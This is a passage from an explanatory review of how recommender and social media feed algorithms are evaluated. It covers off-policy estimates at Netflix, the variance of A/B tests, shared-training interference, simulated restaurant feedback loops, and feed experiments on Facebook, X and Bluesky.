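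The larger drawback is that the method discards most of the data. It keeps, on average, only one visit in $K$, so collecting $T$ matches takes about $KT$ logged visits. *The Use of Bandit Algorithms in Intelligent Interactive Recommender Systems* (2021) could apply the method to Yahoo's news data because the pool never held more than 50 articles. With 50 articles, 36 million visits yield 720,000 matches, enough to measure a 5% click rate to within about 0.05 percentage points. The same number of visits would yield 3,600 matches with 10,000 items and 36 with a million. Even with 3,600 matches, the margin of error would be 0.7 points, which is larger than the gain from most improvements to a recommender.

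### Large catalogues and Netflix's leave-one-out estimates

Most recommenders do not choose at random, and matching on their ordinary logs gives misleading results. Suppose half the visitors to a site are football fans. The old recommender always shows the fans football, and 30% of them click. A new recommender would do the same for the fans but would show everyone else something different from what the old one showed them, and 5% of them would click. The two recommenders make the same choice only for fans, so matching gives an estimate of 30%, while the true rate would be 17.5%. The log contains no evidence of how the other visitors would respond to the new recommendations, and the calculation does not reveal that this evidence is missing.

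Lists make the problem worse, because a page of ten recommendations matches only if all ten are the same and in the same order. Large recommenders also work in stages, with one model retrieving a pool of candidates and later models ranking them. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which describes the measurement framework at Netflix, reports that such pools almost never match exactly. The framework therefore uses partial matches, weighting each by the overlap between the two pools. For example, two pools of 100 films with 90 in common share 90 of 110 distinct films, so the match gets a weight of 0.82. This keeps far more data, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

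Guo and colleagues' framework is mainly for estimating how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed one film from its catalogue, a narrower question than which algorithm is best. The recommender would show its next choice instead, and some of the people who would have watched the missing film would watch the replacement. The framework estimates the loss that remains after this substitution.

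They rely on a part of the system that deliberately explores, and that records the probability of every choice. To simulate a catalogue without the film, they keep two kinds of visit from the log: those where the system's top pick was another film and the system showed it, and those where the top pick was the film but exploration led the system to show its second choice. They weight each visit by the inverse of its recorded probability and compare the result with the same estimate for the full catalogue.

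The number of clicks lost by removing a film can differ greatly from the number of clicks it gets. If a film is the top pick on 20% of visits and 10% of those visitors click on it, it gets 2 clicks per 100 visits. If 9% of the same people would have clicked on the second choice in its place, removing the film reduces total clicks by only 0.2 per 100 visits.

Simulating the removal of an item through every stage of the system would be expensive. For this case, Guo and colleagues multiply two simpler quantities. "Universality" is the share of sessions in which the item was eligible to appear. "Irreplaceability" is the gain from showing it when it was eligible:

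$$
\frac{\sum_j T_j r_j/\pi_j}{\sum_j T_j/\pi_j} - \frac{\sum_j (1-T_j)\, r_j/(1-\pi_j)}{\sum_j (1-T_j)/(1-\pi_j)} .
$$

Here $T_j$ is 1 if the item appeared in session $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\pi_j$ is the probability that it would appear, and $r_j$ is the engagement that followed. An item that adds 2 percentage points of engagement but is eligible in 5% of sessions contributes 0.1 points overall, less than the 0.16 points from an item that adds 0.2 points and is eligible in 80% of sessions.

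Both averages divide by the sum of the weights. Bottou and colleagues rejected this approach for poorly explored systems because it hides missing coverage. Guo and colleagues accept some bias to get steadier estimates. They also limit the probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 and require at least 100 observations.

They checked the method against 11 live tests in which Netflix removed rows of titles from its homepage. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured loss of engagement ($R^2 = 0.82$). This is encouraging but imprecise, because if the figure is a squared correlation, its 95% interval with only 11 tests runs from about 0.45 to 0.95. A squared correlation would also measure only whether the estimates rise and fall with the measured losses, not whether they are the right size.

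The effect of removing a row is also easier to predict than the effect of introducing a new ranking model, as in the tests at Meta, because the log already contains many pages without that row.

The same approach can measure the value of a decision by one of the earlier models. If dropping any single candidate from a model's pool hardly changes engagement, the later stages could do about as well with a different pool. Netflix also tracks the estimates over time. In one case, an item's estimated value fell suddenly while the estimates for similar items stayed steady. Engineers investigated the drop and found an error in how the training data assigned positive labels to that item.

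### When a live test picks the wrong algorithm

Developers usually screen candidate algorithms offline and then use an A/B test to make the final choice. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) found in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that the A/B test can be the less reliable of the two methods. They simulated tests using data from the video app Kuaishou on how much 1,411 users watched of each of 3,327 videos. Because the data cover almost every pairing of user and video, they could calculate which of two recommenders was truly better and count how often each method chose the worse one.

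For two fairly similar recommenders, the A/B test picked the worse one in 27.49% of 10,000 trials. Reweighting the data from one recommender to estimate the performance of both picked the worse one in 9.05%. The log-based method's estimate of the new recommender's performance was noisier than the live measurement, but its estimate of the difference between the two recommenders was more precise.

The explanation lies in the variance of a difference. For two estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$,

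$$
\mathrm{Var}(\hat A-\hat B)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat A)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat A,\hat B).
$$

Suppose the estimate for each recommender has a variance of 4. In an A/B test, the two estimates come from different users, so their covariance is zero and their difference has a variance of 8. If both estimates come from the same log, their errors tend to go in the same direction, because a log that happens to contain many enthusiastic viewers makes both recommenders look good. With a covariance of 3, the variance of the difference is $4+4-6=2$. If one recommender is truly better by 2 and the errors are normally distributed, the wrong recommender comes out ahead 24% of the time in the A/B test and 8% of the time with the shared log.

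In the simulations, most of the A/B test's mistakes were the kind this predicts. In 20.26% of all trials, the test overestimated the worse recommender, underestimated the better one, and so picked the wrong one. With the shared log, this happened in 3.39% of trials.

The advantage holds only if the two recommenders are similar enough to keep the weights small, the log overlaps with the new recommender's choices, and the engineers know the probabilities of those choices. The simulation also held viewers' tastes fixed, while a real log describes an earlier period, when tastes may have differed. Engineers also cannot tell from a log whether the new software is slow or has a bug. The result therefore shows a weakness in how engineers usually analyse A/B tests, but gives them little reason to stop running them.

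### Using policy overlap within an A/B test

Konishi and colleagues remove this weakness by introducing an imaginary recommender between the two real ones. They use the data from group A to estimate the difference between A and the middle recommender, and the data from group B to estimate the difference between the middle recommender and B. Each step compares two similar policies on shared data. They then choose the middle recommender that minimises the main part of the variance, and it cancels out of the final formula. With $n$ users in each group, the estimated lead of A over B is

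$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{p_i^A-p_i^B}{p_i^A+p_i^B}\; r_i .
$$

The sum runs over the users in both groups. For user $i$, $p_i^A$ and $p_i^B$ are the probabilities that A and B would show the video this user saw, and $r_i$ is the user's response. The fraction is 1 if only A would show the video and −1 if only B would, so two recommenders that never show the same video give the ordinary difference between averages. If A shows a video 10% of the time and B shows it 12% of the time, the fraction is −0.09, and the response gets little weight. A user who would probably have seen the same video in either group tells us little about which recommender is better, but an ordinary A/B test includes the full noise of that user's response.

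In the simulations, this method needed 100 to 200 observations to bring the error rate down to 5%, compared with 350 to 400 for ordinary averages. It can do worse in special cases, such as when every user responds in exactly the same way. Ordinary averages would then have no noise, while the weighted sum would still vary with the videos shown. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, fixes this by first subtracting a suitable constant from the responses. He proves that the variance is then never higher than that of ordinary averages, and that it is lower whenever the policies overlap and some noise remains in the overlapping region.

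*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2026) derives the same weights in a different way and shows how much the gain depends on the similarity of the policies. In simulations with equal groups, the variance fell by a factor of about 19 for similar policies, 2.8 for moderately different ones and 1.1 for very different ones.

The gain also shrinks when the outcome follows a long series of recommendations, such as a purchase at the end of a month. For example, if one policy never makes a certain kind of recommendation and another makes it 5% of the time, they are nearly identical on any one occasion, but the second has only a 19% chance of avoiding it 32 times in a row. Errors in estimated probabilities also accumulate over the series. Sakhi and colleagues therefore propose a cautious version that gives more weight to ordinary averages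 when the probabilities are doubtful. In a simulated recommender with up to 32 steps, it had a lower error than ordinary averages at every length they tested.

Overlap also changes how an engineer should divide the traffic. Jeunen compared a cautious policy, which showed one safe item 95% of the time, with a policy that spread half of its choices over 100 items. The best design gave 81% of the traffic to the more varied policy, which reduced variance by about 18% compared with an even split. For ranked lists, he replaces the probability of choosing an item with the probability that the user will see it, so two lists need not match exactly.

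All three papers test their methods in simulations, so the size of the gain on a live site is uncertain. The methods also require every logged choice to have a known or estimable probability, so they can't evaluate many of the changes that A/B tests measure, such as a new page layout.

### When both groups train on the same data

Sakhi and colleagues assume that the recommendations one user receives do not affect other users. An A/B test of two recommenders often violates this assumption, because both versions retrain on a shared log.

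Consider a video site with 100,000 visits a day. Its best existing video has a click rate of 10%. Ten new videos arrive. One has a click rate of 20% and the others 5%, but the site doesn't yet know which is which. Algorithm A always shows the video with the highest recorded click rate. Algorithm B does the same on 90% of visits and shows a random new video on the other 10%. Suppose neither algorithm uses a new video's click rate until the video has been shown on 1,000 visits.

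If the site used only A, it would show the old favourite indefinitely and have a click rate of 10%. If it used only B, each new video would get 1,000 views on the first day. B would find the hit and show it on 90% of visits from then on. Its click rate would be $0.9\times20+0.1\times6.5=18.65\%$, since the new videos average 6.5%.

Now suppose each algorithm serves half the visitors and both train on all the data. After two days, B's exploration has produced enough views to identify the hit, and A learns about it from the shared log. A then shows the hit to all its visitors and gets a click rate of 20%. B still uses a tenth of its visits to explore, so it appears 1.35 points worse. The site would keep A, stop exploring, and miss the next hit.

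| Design | Click rate of A | Click rate of B | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm running the whole site | 10% | 18.65% | +8.65 points |
| A/B test with shared training data | 20% | 18.65% | −1.35 points |
| Separate training data, half the visitors each | 10% | 18.65% | +8.65 points |
| Separate training data, B on 5% of visitors, first week | 10% | 9.65% | −0.35 points |

Neither more users nor the overlap methods would correct the error. Once both algorithms have found the hit, they show the same video most of the time, so the weighted estimate would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

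The most direct remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own visitors. This removes the bias in the example, but it leaves each algorithm with less data than it would have after launch. With half the visitors, B takes two days to find the hit instead of one. With 5% of them, each new video gets only 50 views a day, and B takes 20 days. A one-week test would then include the losses from exploring but none of the gains, as the last row of the table shows. The engineers also have to train and maintain two models.

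Weighted training is meant to waste less data. Each algorithm trains on the whole log, but every case gets a weight equal to its probability if that algorithm ran the whole site, divided by its probability in the test. On the first day of an evenly split test, A shows the old favourite on every visit and B shows it on 90%, so it appears on 95% of all visits. These visits therefore get a weight of $1/0.95 \approx 1.05$ in A's training and $0.9/0.95 \approx 0.95$ in B's. Each new video would appear on 1% of visits if B ran the whole site and on none if A did. It appears on 0.5% of visits in the test, so those visits get a weight of 2 in B's training and 0 in A's.

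Both algorithms can now use everything in the log about the old favourite, and A does not benefit from B's exploration. The weights restore the mix of data that B would have after launch, but not the amount. Counting 500 views twice does not make them as informative as 1,000 views. If B had 5% of the visitors, the weight would be 20, and a few lucky clicks could mislead the model. The method also requires the probabilities of all the choices, or a classifier to estimate them.

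A site can also assign users to algorithms in whole groups, chosen so that different groups watch different videos. If B serves all the Spanish-speaking viewers and A all the Korean-speaking ones, what B learns is of little use to A. But the test becomes much less precise, because people in a group tend to behave alike. The variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between their behaviour. With a million users in 100 groups and a correlation of only 0.001, the factor is 11, so the test is about as precise as one with 91,000 independent users. Some bias also remains, because a few videos are popular in every group.

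Correcting the estimate after an ordinary test can make it less accurate. Sakhi and colleagues tried an existing correction for a related kind of interference, in which earlier actions change the conditions for later ones. In their simulation, the corrected estimate was unbiased but so noisy that ordinary averages were more accurate at every length of interaction.

### Retraining and restaurant visits in four simulated cities

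An A/B test that lasts a few weeks, even with separate training data, cannot show what happens after years of retraining. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* by simulating restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They took the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents per area from phone location data and repeated them for about three simulated years. On every food trip, a recommender suggested up to 20 venues within a realistic distance, and the resident went to one of them. Once a venue reached its weekly capacity, the recommender stopped suggesting it until the following week.

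In one version, the recommender retrained every week on the previous four months of visits. In the control condition, it trained once at the start, and everything else stayed the same. Weng and colleagues then counted how many of the original venues had received no visits from the simulated residents in the previous three months. These are the results for Boston:

| Basis of the recommendations | Offline accuracy | Unvisited, weekly retraining | Unvisited, trained once |
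|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's own past visits | 0.322 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| Similar venues | 0.308 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| Similar people | 0.271 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| Where everyone goes next | 0.066 | 47.1% | 12.0% |

The accuracy score is higher when the algorithm ranks the venue a resident visited near the top of its list. In the first row, retraining raised the unvisited share from 15.1% to 45.8%, so it accounts for $(45.8-15.1)/45.8=67\%$ of the loss. Across all four areas and all four algorithms, retraining accounted for between 55% and 75% of the loss. Retraining has this effect because a venue without a visit for four months disappears from the training data, so the recommender stops suggesting it and it gets no more visits.

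The accuracy score, which is calculated from visits that the recommender did not influence, is a poor guide to these losses. Recommending similar venues instead of past favourites lowers accuracy by 4 to 5% but reduces the number of unvisited venues in every area. The most accurate algorithm also left residents 15 to 21% more segregated by income than in the original data, because it kept sending them back to familiar places.

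Weng and colleagues also tested a change to the ranking that moves less popular venues up the list. In Boston, it reduced the number of unvisited venues by 54 to 75% but lowered accuracy by at most 15%, so an engineer who judged it by offline accuracy would reject it.

A simulation can run the same city twice with only the retraining rule changed, which no platform can do with a real city. The comparison therefore has no confounders, and it shows that retraining causes most of the loss in the simulated cities. Whether retraining does so in real cities depends on the equations for people's behaviour, which Weng and colleagues had to assume. In the main simulations, residents followed the recommendations on every food trip, so a venue the recommender dropped could never recover. When simulated Boston residents followed fewer recommendations, fewer venues went unvisited under every algorithm.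 The restaurants in the model also do not advertise or cut their prices when business is slow.

An "unvisited" restaurant has no simulated visitors but can still have customers, because the location data cover between 65,525 and 290,977 other people per area whose visits the simulation left unchanged. To find out how many restaurants would lose business, a platform could stop retraining in some cities and continue in others. It would have to count all the customers at each restaurant, including those who never use the app.

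## What switching feed algorithms on and off showed at Facebook and X

A feed algorithm picks and orders the posts a social media user sees, largely by predicting which ones will get a reaction. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Many people suspect that feed algorithms make politics more hostile. The obvious way to test this is to switch the algorithm off for a random group of users. Facebook had tried switching it off internally. According to Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*, the longer users had a chronological feed, the less they used the site, posted and came back. The first large test of political effects took place during the 2020 US election.

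### Three months of chronological feeds

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that academics ran with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In August 2020, Meta placed invitations to take part at the top of users' feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group of those who consented had chronological feeds, while the others kept the algorithm. The chronological group had about 7,200 people on Facebook and 8,800 on Instagram.

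They spent much less time on the platforms, and some of them moved to TikTok and YouTube. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the share of posts from untrustworthy sources in their Facebook feeds rose by more than two thirds, and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed.

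Political attitudes did not detectably change in three months. The surveys covered issue polarization (how far apart people are on policy), affective polarization (how much they dislike the other party), political knowledge and several other attitudes. Clegg (2023), writing on Meta's behalf in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, said that this and three related papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization.

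The experiment supports a narrower claim, because switching off the algorithm changed many things at once and some of the effects may have cancelled out. Less incivility could have made people warmer towards the other party while more untrustworthy content made them colder. The participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds, so the algorithm still influenced what those friends read and shared. This form of interference would tend to make the two groups more alike.

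### The control condition moved

Meta also changed the algorithm during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. University College Dublin dates the first to around the start of November, about six weeks into the experiment. The control group therefore had the usual algorithm for the first part of the study and an emergency version for much of the rest.

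Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news article views on Facebook fell by around 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found that this kind of content was 40.9% less common in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of that difference.

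The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, as Bagchi and colleagues note, but it did not report the emergency changes. The experiment measured one causal quantity, and the criticism concerns another. Let $C$ be the chronological feed, $A_0$ the usual algorithm, and $A_1$ the algorithm that Facebook actually ran that autumn, emergency changes included. For any average outcome $Y$,

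$$
\underbrace{Y(C)-Y(A_0)}_{\text{compared with the usual algorithm}} = \underbrace{Y(C)-Y(A_1)}_{\text{measured in the experiment}} + \underbrace{Y(A_1)-Y(A_0)}_{\text{effect of the emergency changes}} .
$$

The measured term is the comparison that Guess and colleagues made. Randomisation makes it trustworthy, because both groups lived through the same election and differed only in their feeds. Bagchi and colleagues care about the term on the left, which is the effect of Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month. Calculating that from the measured term requires the effect of the emergency changes, which the experiment couldn't measure because no group kept the usual algorithm throughout.

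We can roughly estimate how much the emergency changes mattered for untrustworthy content. On a scale where its share of the chronological feed is 100, its share of the ranked feed was 59. If the changes cut the ranked share by 24% from 3 November (51 of the 91 days) and left chronological feeds alone, the share under the usual algorithm would have been about 68, and the gap between the feeds would have been 32 instead of 41. If the cut had applied to the whole period, the gap would have been 22. On these assumptions, the usual algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference would have been only about half to three quarters of the published figure.

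The 24% figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing Facebook before and after the election, with no control group, and because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. A surge of false claims about the election result could also have hidden part of the drop.

Nobody has estimated how the emergency version's effect on political attitudes differed from the usual algorithm's. The emergency version may have shown people unusually calm content, so the usual algorithm could have had an effect that the experiment missed. This objection applies fully to Clegg's conclusion about key features of the platforms, because that conclusion depends on the usual algorithm. It applies much less to the narrower finding that chronological feeds did no better than what Facebook was running at the time. *Science*, which had published the paper, ran an editorial to make the caveat more prominent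 but did not correct the paper, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes were made. Someone with the dates could measure the usual algorithm's effect on what people saw by comparing the two feeds for September and October alone. However, six weeks leaves even less time for attitudes to change.

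Nobody can repeat the experiment under the original conditions. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that it took place before Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021 under pressure from TikTok. By the time the result was published, it described an earlier version of the platform.

### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

The Facebook experiment could only show what happens when people who are used to an algorithm lose it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers needed no help from the company. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed they had been using. Of these users, 76% had been using the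 ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one.

The team then assigned everyone at random to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Of the 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed, the team had told 580 to switch to the ranked feed and 626 to stay. Of the 3,759 who had started on the ranked feed, it had told 1,841 to switch to the chronological one.

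Not everyone obeyed. In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time. A smaller group had installed a browser extension that recorded the setting, and 89% of them were on the right feed. Dropping the others would be a mistake, because people who ignore instructions may differ politically from people who follow them. Gauthier and colleagues therefore compare everyone by assignment. If $Z=1$ means assignment to the algorithm and $Z=0$ assignment to the chronological feed, the intention-to-treat effect is

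$$
\text{ITT} = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=0].
$$

This is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of telling people to use a feed, whether or not they do. If 85% of each group complied, then 85% of one group and 15% of the other used the algorithm, a difference of 70 points. Suppose also that the instruction affected attitudes only through the feed, and that nobody chose a feed because they were told to use the other one. The effect on people who would follow either instruction is then the intention-to-treat effect divided by 0.7, so 0.12 becomes about 0.17. The margin of error grows in the same proportion, so the correction doesn't make a doubtful effect more certain.

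These are the intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more use of X or more conservative views.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
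| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The combined index is the best single measure, because testing many attitudes separately makes a false positive more likely. The 95% interval for the effect of switching the algorithm on is 0.04 to 0.21. An effect of 0.12 would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 55th percentile. Partisanship and affective polarization did not change in either direction. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample is too small to test this reliably.

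The switching-off result is precise enough to be evidence of an asymmetry. That experiment was the larger of the two, and its published p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect. A full reversal would be −0.12, far outside that range. Without this precision, a significant effect in one direction and a non-significant one in the other could simply mean that the second experiment was too noisy.

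Google's advertising experiments suggest a way to describe the difference. Write $Y(s,h)$ for the attitudes of people who see feed $s$ and used feed $h$ before, with $A$ for the algorithm and $C$ for the chronological feed:

$$
\text{on: } Y(A,C)-Y(C,C), \qquad \text{off: } Y(C,A)-Y(A,A).
$$

If users' past exposure to an algorithm made no difference, switching it on would have exactly the opposite effect to switching it off. Meta's experiment measured only the effect of switching it off and, like the X experiment, found that this had no effect on people's views. The algorithm may still have changed those views earlier. The null result is therefore a fair guide to what would happen if a platform removed ranking for its existing users, but not to what would happen if new users never had it.

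### Why the effect might not reverse

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm changes which accounts people follow. It shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, and they start following some of them. Posts from those accounts then appear in their chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off doesn't undo the change.

The browser extension provides evidence about the first step. It saved the first 100 posts in both feeds for the same person, so differences between people can't explain differences between the feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the ranked ones. The share of liberal posts rose less, from 32.0% to 33.0%, and the share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Posts averaged 2,781 likes in the chronological feeds and 13,212 in the ranked ones. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza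 University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm was promoting whatever got reactions, which happened to be more conservative in that time and place. If so, the same algorithm could make opinion more liberal in another country.

For the second step, the team collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.17 standard deviations. In particular, they followed more conservative activists. They did not follow more liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change whom people followed.

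The third step is the most direct test. The extension could save a person's chronological feed even if they had spent seven weeks on the ranked one. The chronological feed depends on whom the person follows, so any difference in it must come largely from new follows. The share of conservative posts was 9 percentage points higher (a relative increase of 60%) in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of those who had not. There was no difference before the experiment. But only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the full sample, fewer than 150 of them had started on the chronological feed.

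So the algorithm probably changes whom people follow, but it is less clear whether this is why attitudes persist. Following is a mediator that the study did not randomise, so people whose views had already moved to the right might have followed conservative accounts as a result. The study also never switched the algorithm on for somebody and then off again. The evidence that its influence continues after it is switched off comes from other people, who had been using the ranked feed before the study began.

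The rival explanation is that the two groups of users differed from the start. Users had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological feed had rejected the default. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. They may also react more strongly to a ranked feed. Each effect would then be correct for its own group, but the difference between the effects would not be evidence of persistence, because users were randomised within each group, not assigned to the groups at random.

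Gauthier and colleagues checked this in two ways. They reweighted each group to match the other's demographic profile, and the asymmetry remained. They also used the background data to predict which feed each person would have started on. The effects did not vary significantly with the predicted feed, although they did with the actual one. That rules out the recorded characteristics as the main explanation, but past exposure and unrecorded traits both remain possible, since either would produce this pattern. Gauthier and colleagues mention one such trait, a desire for control, which could lead someone both to reject the default and to respond differently to it. The Facebook advertising study is a reason for caution, because adjusting for thousands of recorded features still left large errors.

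The raw averages provide another clue:

| Feed before → feed during the study | Republican share of policy priorities | Investigating Trump is unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithm | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithm → algorithm | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithm → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

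The group that used the chronological feed throughout stands out. Seven weeks of the algorithm brought users who switched from the chronological feed to about the level of long-standing algorithm users, as persistence would predict. Under the rival explanation, this match is a coincidence, which is possible because the groups also differ in education and age, and the margins of error are several points wide. The pattern makes persistence the more likely explanation but doesn't establish it.

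A new, fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this question. Researchers would switch the algorithm on for chronological users, wait seven weeks, and switch it off again for a random half of them. If the shift in attitudes remained in that half, its persistence could not be due to differences between people who choose different feeds. The researchers could also ask a random subset of those switched back to unfollow every account they had added. If the shift faded only in that subset, the added follows would be the likely reason it persisted in the others.

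### Moving only the hostile posts

We learn little about which part of an algorithm matters by replacing all of it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranking and moved only one kind of post. Their browser extension intercepted the ranked feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored each political post on eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

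The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary feeds and seven of altered ones, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds passed through the same server with the same delay of about three seconds, so slower loading could not explain the results. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

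| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party (0–100 scale) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more anger and sadness when they saw more of them. These emotional effects were no longer detectable in the survey after the study.

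Affective polarization therefore changed within a week, although seven weeks of X's whole algorithm and three months without Facebook's had no detectable effect on it. These results are compatible because switching feeds changes the amount of hostile content only incidentally and also brings in entertainment, news and strangers' posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of the content they suspected of increasing polarization. Their result is more useful to an engineer because it links an effect to one component that a platform could change.

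The sizes of the effects are less certain than their directions. A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% reduction, which is odd if the effect is proportional to exposure. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could differ from each other. The extra posts also came from outside the participant's feed, and hostile posts from unfamiliar accounts may have more impact. All participants had feeds with at least 5% political posts. The final survey came a day after the treatment ended, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasts.

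Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, and suggest that a platform could make such a change with little loss of engagement. Reposts fell from 0.74% to 0.46% of posts when hostile content moved down and rose from 0.52% to 1.07% when it moved up. Neither difference was significant in a sample of this size, but a company that depends on engagement would want a larger test before assuming there was no effect.

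### When the people who post adapt

All three experiments changed what some people read while leaving the rest of the platform unchanged. A permanent change for everyone would also affect what people write. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking rewards some messages, so people learn to post what spreads, which gradually changes the supply of posts available to everyone. This effect could be large even if the effect on each reader's opinions is weak.

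The Facebook experiment could not have detected it because too few users were on chronological feeds. Iyer mentions 208 million active adult users in the United States whose political leaning Facebook could estimate. Only 7,200 people, or about one user in 29,000, had chronological feeds. Someone with a thousand American followers would on average have had 0.03 followers on chronological feeds, and so no reason to post differently.

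Suppose that 10% of all posts are angry and that the algorithm raises their share of the feed to 20%. An experiment that gives some users a chronological feed would show angry posts falling from 20% to 10% of what those users see. Now suppose the platform switches everyone to a chronological feed. Anger no longer brings a larger audience, so people write half as many angry posts, and the share falls to about 5%. The full effect is about 15 points, but the experiment measures only 10. Adding participants would not recover the other 5, because both groups draw on the same supply of posts, so the algorithm's effect on what people write cancels out of the comparison.

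Adaptation could also work in the opposite direction. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, so people who want attention might post the same angry message ten times a day. As with advertisers who revise their bids, we need to know how users will change their posting before we can predict where the system will settle.

There is some evidence that people who post respond to how posts are ranked. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) cites research in which pressure to perform well under ranking made different creators' posts more alike. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) develops an economic model in which a platform can sustain only some creators, and whole categories of content may disappear. Neither paper gives a figure that could be added to the result at Facebook or X. *Moving towards informative and actionable social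 media research* (2025) argues that ordinary randomised trials are ill-suited to outcomes such as the polarization of a whole society, because they treat people as independent of one another. An experiment on entire communities could capture more of the response, but randomising groups would make its estimates less precise.

### Experiments on open platforms

Most researchers cannot change a platform's ranking. They can instead use a choice the platform already offers, as Gauthier and colleagues did, or alter the page in the user's browser, as Piccardi and colleagues did. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer option, which is to experiment on open platforms such as Bluesky, a network similar to X, where outsiders can build and run parts of the service, including feeds, apps and moderation tools.

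Researchers run a feed on Bluesky called Paper Skygest, which shows each user posts about scientific publications from the people they follow. According to the paper *Paper Skygest* (2026), the website Graze.social alone hosts thousands of custom feeds, many with tens of thousands of users. To compare two algorithms, researchers can write both and assign users to them at random.

A team led by William Brady at Northwestern University tested feeds on Bluesky over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (Northwestern University, 2026) reports that ranking by engagement amplified toxic and morally charged political posts, and that a fairly simple redesign reduced this without making people enjoy the platform less.

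This arrangement would have prevented much of the dispute over the 2020 study. If researchers also write the control group's ranking code, they can freeze it during the experiment and publish it afterwards. The posts it ranks will still change with the news, but they will change for both groups at the same time.

Researchers have less control over how people use the feeds. A custom feed on Bluesky appears next to the platform's own, so a participant can leave it with one tap. Researchers therefore need an intention-to-treat analysis, just as on X. People who join Bluesky and install a research feed may also differ from the average user of a larger platform.

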